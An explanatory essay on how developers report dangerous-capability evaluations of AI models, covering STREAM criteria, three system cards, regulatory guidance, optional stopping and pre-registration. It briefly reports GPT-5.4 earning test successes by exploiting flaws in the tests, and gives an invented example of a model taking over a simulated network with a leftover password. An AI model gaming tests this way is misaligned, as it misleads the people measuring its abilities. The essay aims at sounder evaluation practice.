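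Counting how many rows agree can mislead, however, because the rows share most of their data, some fit better than others, and an analyst can add a dozen similar versions of a favourite method. It is better to settle the list of choices before testing a new model and to give more weight to the curves that predict unseen tasks well. Even in a complete table, every row would rest on the same 31 long tasks or fewer, and only new tasks can show whether those 31 were typical.

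## Reporting standards and what they leave out

Outside researchers could re-estimate METR's time horizons with their own methods because METR publishes results for individual runs. For most dangerous capability evaluations, outsiders have only the developer's system card, which may not give the number of runs, let alone the reason the team stopped testing. Several groups have proposed rules for what developers and evaluators should report.

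### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reports on tests of dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The criteria apply to benchmarks, not uplift trials. Five of them directly concern choices that can distort a result.

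| Topic | What a report should contain |
|---|---|
| Ruling a capability in or out | The scores that would suggest the model has or lacks the capability, the reasons for choosing them, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Representative statistics | The most relevant ones, usually the mean and the maximum, with a reason for the choice |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure, and the number of runs |
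| Alternative test conditions | Results with different safeguards, tools or other major changes, or a statement that the developer tested none |
| Falsification | The results that would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer pre-registered them |

A similar rule for uplift trials would have spared readers of Anthropic's 2025 planning trial from guessing what "± 13%" meant.

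STREAM's criteria still require the developer to give a threshold but not the statistic it applies to, so the developer could choose between the mean and the maximum after seeing both. In one of STREAM's sample answers, a fictional model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and scores 68.8% on its best run. In another, a developer has registered in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. If both answers described the same test, the average would fall below the threshold and the best run would fall above it.

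The interval in the sample answer appears to reflect only variation between runs. Suppose the test had 48 questions, as in another sample answer, and the model always answered a third correctly, always failed another third, and had an even chance on the rest. The margin of error for its performance on similar questions would be about 12 percentage points instead of 5, and the upper limit would be 59%, just under the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators choose which measure of uncertainty to report, so a report could earn full credit with the narrower interval.

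STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not of the test. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. Leaving readers to judge the test is reasonable, but it works only if the criteria cover the flaws that matter.

The hypothetical developer tests in batches of ten and stops as soon as the overall success rate is 10% or lower. It could report a 20% threshold set in advance, one success in ten runs, an exact interval of 0.3% to 45%, and a good reason for not testing other conditions. Each of those answers could earn full credit. An attentive reader would see from the wide interval that the test had not ruled out a rate above 20%, but would not learn that the team would have kept testing if the first batch's success rate had been above 10%.

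### Three system cards

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), applied it to system cards from spring 2025, which predate the standard. They chose the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts graded most of the benchmarks separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

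Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23. Eight of these were fully satisfied by at least one card for at least one benchmark, and another eight were partly satisfied. Reporting on individual benchmarks was much less complete. OpenAI's card at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's card and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

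No card met any of the remaining seven criteria, even in part. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: an example question, full details of the elicitation, and concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. The lack of falsification conditions matters most for unplanned analysis. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not say how the results would have combined to produce a higher risk level. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. If a company decides what its results mean only after seeing them, it can find a reason to discount the worrying ones, and readers can't tell whether it would have accepted the same reason for discounting reassuring ones.

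One of the case studies shows how much an alternative test condition can reveal. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

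The grades are limited because the graders had written the standard themselves, examined three cards from a few months of one year, and accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but practice in 2026 was still uneven, as the different ways of counting attempts show.

### Binding rules and voluntary advice

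STREAM is voluntary, as is most other guidance on evaluations. The main exception is in the European Union, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but those that sign commit to its terms.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. An evaluation that ends as soon as the score looks safe arguably lacks internal validity, because the result depends partly on when the testers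 chose to stop. A regulator could make that argument, but a rule that named optional stopping would be easier to enforce.

The US approach is advisory. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and said consistent practices in the field were only beginning to emerge. The international network, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, built on that draft in its own guide in July. The network wrote its guide for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It left uplift studies and tests of AI agents to other guides, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

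OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) deals with agents directly. It recommends that evaluators state whether they are measuring a capability, testing safeguards or comparing models, because each purpose needs a different setup. It also recommends that they report the budget, including tokens, attempts and retries, and where possible the expected cost per success. Expected cost per success is more useful than pass@k to someone assessing an attacker. If a run costs $85, an attacker would spend about $1,700 per success with a model that succeeds in 5% of runs, and $170 with one that succeeds in half of them.

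Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) covers tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, such as whether it answers a dangerous question, rather than tests of its capabilities. Its warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" applies to both kinds of test.

| Information about the test | STREAM | OpenAI | International network |
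|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of questions and runs | Number of attempts | Power analysis where possible, and several runs per question |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | Not requested | Yes |
| Plans made in advance | Whether thresholds and falsification conditions came first | For comparisons, the shared setup | Pre-registration is "considered best practice" |
| Stopping rule | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |
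| Looks at the data | Not requested | Not requested | A label on each log for the purpose of the run |
| Abandoned settings | Results under major alternative conditions | Not requested | A record of settings tried and discarded |
| Excluded or rescored runs | Not requested | Disqualified successes, refusals and faulty tasks | A record of problems and how evaluators dealt with them |

### The missing stopping rule

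None of the three documents tells evaluators to report why they stopped testing. OpenAI comes closest, asking evaluators to call a result a lower bound if the model's score is still rising at the largest budget they can manage. In AISI's network tests, for example, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the limit. Readers can tell from the label that more effort would probably have raised the score, but not whether the evaluators stopped because they liked the score they had.

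A developer can also keep training a model until it passes, without reporting that stopping rule. The commentator nostalgebraist noticed that Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes running the same tests on many snapshots of a model and using the results to guide its training. The commentator infers that Anthropic would continue until enough tests passed and then release that snapshot. These were alignment tests, but the statistical problem is the same for capability tests. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten equally unsafe snapshots will pass, provided the results are independent. A report on the released snapshot alone would show that pass and omit the other results.

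The network's advice on running tests shows why it matters how often evaluators look at their results. It recommends starting with small runs and checking that results are "broadly in the expected range" before paying for the full evaluation. This is a sensible way to catch software faults, but a team that debugs only surprising results will correct errors in only one direction, as Anthropic did when it rechecked only the alarming answers in its staff survey. The network also tells outside evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. That can expose a badly configured model, though it may also pull a supposedly independent result towards the developer's.

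The network gives better advice on abandoned settings than the other two do. It tells evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why they chose the final one. A reader who knows that a 46% score came from the best of ten prompts can expect a lower score in new runs. However, the record doesn't help readers unless evaluators publish it.

OpenAI gives the best advice on reporting rescored runs. It cites METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, which fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. OpenAI wants evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. Evaluators should also report how many runs they started, so that readers can tell whether any are missing from the results.

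These omissions are surprising because medicine has required such details for years. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for clinical trials, as a precedent for STREAM. Under CONSORT, researchers explain how they chose the sample size, describe any interim analyses and rules for stopping early, and account for participants who dropped out or were excluded. AI evaluators could adopt those items almost word for word, with runs in place of participants.

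### A filled-in example

The report below describes an invented evaluation with ten runs. A developer wants to know whether a new model can take over a simulated company network. The developer has decided to add stricter safeguards unless the test rules out a success rate of 30%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model takes over the network in less than 30% of runs of up to 50 million tokens. |
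| Plan | The team filed it with an outside evaluator on 2 March, three days before the first counted run. |
| Decision rule | No successes in ten runs support the claim. One or more successes mean stricter safeguards. |
| Risk of error | A model with a 30% success rate would pass 3% of the time. A model with a 1% rate would fail 10% of the time. |
| Exploration | The team tried six scaffolds on a different network, with four runs each. They succeeded 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 times. The team kept the last and abandoned the other five. |
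| Stopping rule | Testing ends after ten valid runs, whatever the results. |
| Looks at the results | The team looked after five runs, to check the equipment, and after all ten. The first look could not end the test. |
| Excluded runs | The team started 11 runs and excluded one because a server failed. It ran a replacement, as planned. |
| Results in order | Six failures, a success, a failure, a disqualified success, a failure. |
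| Disqualified success | The model used a password that the network's builders had left in a file by mistake. The plan did not cover this case. The team counted the run as a failure. |
| Estimate | 1 of 10, with an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 45%. Counting the disqualified success gives 2 of 10, with an interval of 3% to 56%. |
| Unplanned runs | The model succeeded in one of three extra runs with 100 million tokens, so 50 million may understate its ability. |
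| Conclusion | The model can take over the network. The test does not rule out a 30% success rate, so the developer will add the stricter safeguards. |

The developer could have truthfully described the same work in very different ways. If it had stopped after six runs, it could have reported that the model never succeeded, with an upper bound of 39% on its success rate. A team looking for a striking result could have reported that the model succeeded in one of three runs with a larger budget, and left out the other ten runs.

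The extra entries also help readers judge the awkward decisions. Whether the stray password should count as a success is debatable, but it doesn't affect the outcome, because one genuine success was enough to trigger the safeguards. Readers might also criticize the plan itself because 30% is far too high a threshold for an attacker who can retry, in which case the developer would need a larger test.

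### Time pressure

The most practical objection to registering such a plan is that developers have no time for it. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write their reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams testing under intense pressure. AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

This objection is weak for a repeated test, because a team can write the plan while the model is still in training and reuse most of it for the next model. The plan in the example fits on one page. Under the international network's definition of pre-registration, evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model.

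The objection is stronger for a new test, because evaluators often discover its flaws only by running it. They can reduce this problem by debugging the test on an older model and registering the plan before they run it on the new model. This won't find every flaw, since a weaker model may never reach the later stages of a long task. If the new model exposes another flaw, the team can change the plan and report the change, as the invented team did with the password.

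Reed and colleagues propose a looser form of registration for the final judgment about risk, which usually combines many tests. A developer would publish in advance examples of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than it expects. The list would not be binding, and the developer could revise its interpretation as it learned more. It could therefore still explain away a bad result, but readers would see that it had changed its mind. That seems a fair compromise while nobody agrees on how much weight each test deserves.

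### The need to explore

A more fundamental objection is that elicitation depends on exploration. Evaluators find a model's full ability by trying a prompt, reading the transcript and trying something better. A plan that fixed the prompt in advance would make evaluators more likely to miss a capability. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure".

Evaluators can explore freely and then test the result separately. The network recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five tasks for informal experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the last part until tuning is over. The network describes failing to separate tuning from final testing as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

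Reserving only some tasks for the final score makes the final test smaller. If AISI kept a quarter of its 95 hacking puzzles for that score, it would have about 24. With one run per puzzle and a success rate near 50%, the standard error would double from about 5 to 10 percentage points. A quarter of its six longest tasks would be one or two. The network says its percentages are only a starting point, and for expensive tasks it makes more sense to explore on a practice version, as in the invented example, or to collect new runs on the same task and limit the claim to that task.

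Existence claims don't need this second stage, provided the transcript shows no cheating. Rate claims and rule-out claims do.

Separate runs also don't protect rule-out claims from poor exploration. A developer could explore lazily, settle on a poor prompt, and then run a flawless registered test that the model fails. The developer can't register the best prompt before finding it, but it can register how many weeks it will search, how many settings it will try, how much computing it will use, and what would justify stopping early. An outside evaluator could then check whether the developer had done that much.

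### Details that could help attackers

Some information is too dangerous to publish. A full set of test questions about biological weapons could help someone build one, and an account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards could help others do the same. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their methods private.

This objection applies to only part of a report. The number of runs, the stopping rule and the reason for excluding a run rarely reveal anything about how to cause harm. Thresholds can be more sensitive because they may indicate which step of a process the developer considers hardest. Anthropic withholds some of them. Example questions are also sensitive, but STREAM accepts heavily redacted ones.

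A developer can register a sensitive plan without revealing it by running the file through a cryptographic hash function, which converts it into a short string of characters, and publishing the string. Changing even a comma would produce a different string, so an evaluator who is later shown the plan can compute the string again and confirm that the plan is unchanged. However, a developer could register ten plans with different thresholds and reveal only the one that suits the results. Filing every plan with an outside organisation that counts them would prevent this.

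Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

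Whether this can adequately replace publication depends on the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, under an arrangement that predates the new access. A reviewer who sees only a finished report cannot count the runs the company left out of it.

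In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, and adds that AI companies don't usually make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with inside access verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results.

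Pre-registration gives the evaluator simple facts to check. When an evaluator states that a model is safe, readers have to trust its judgment about everything it saw. They have to take much less on trust when it states that the developer filed one plan on 2 March, started 11 runs, excluded one for a server fault and followed its stopping rule. If anyone doubts that statement, the developer can make the logs available to a second evaluator.
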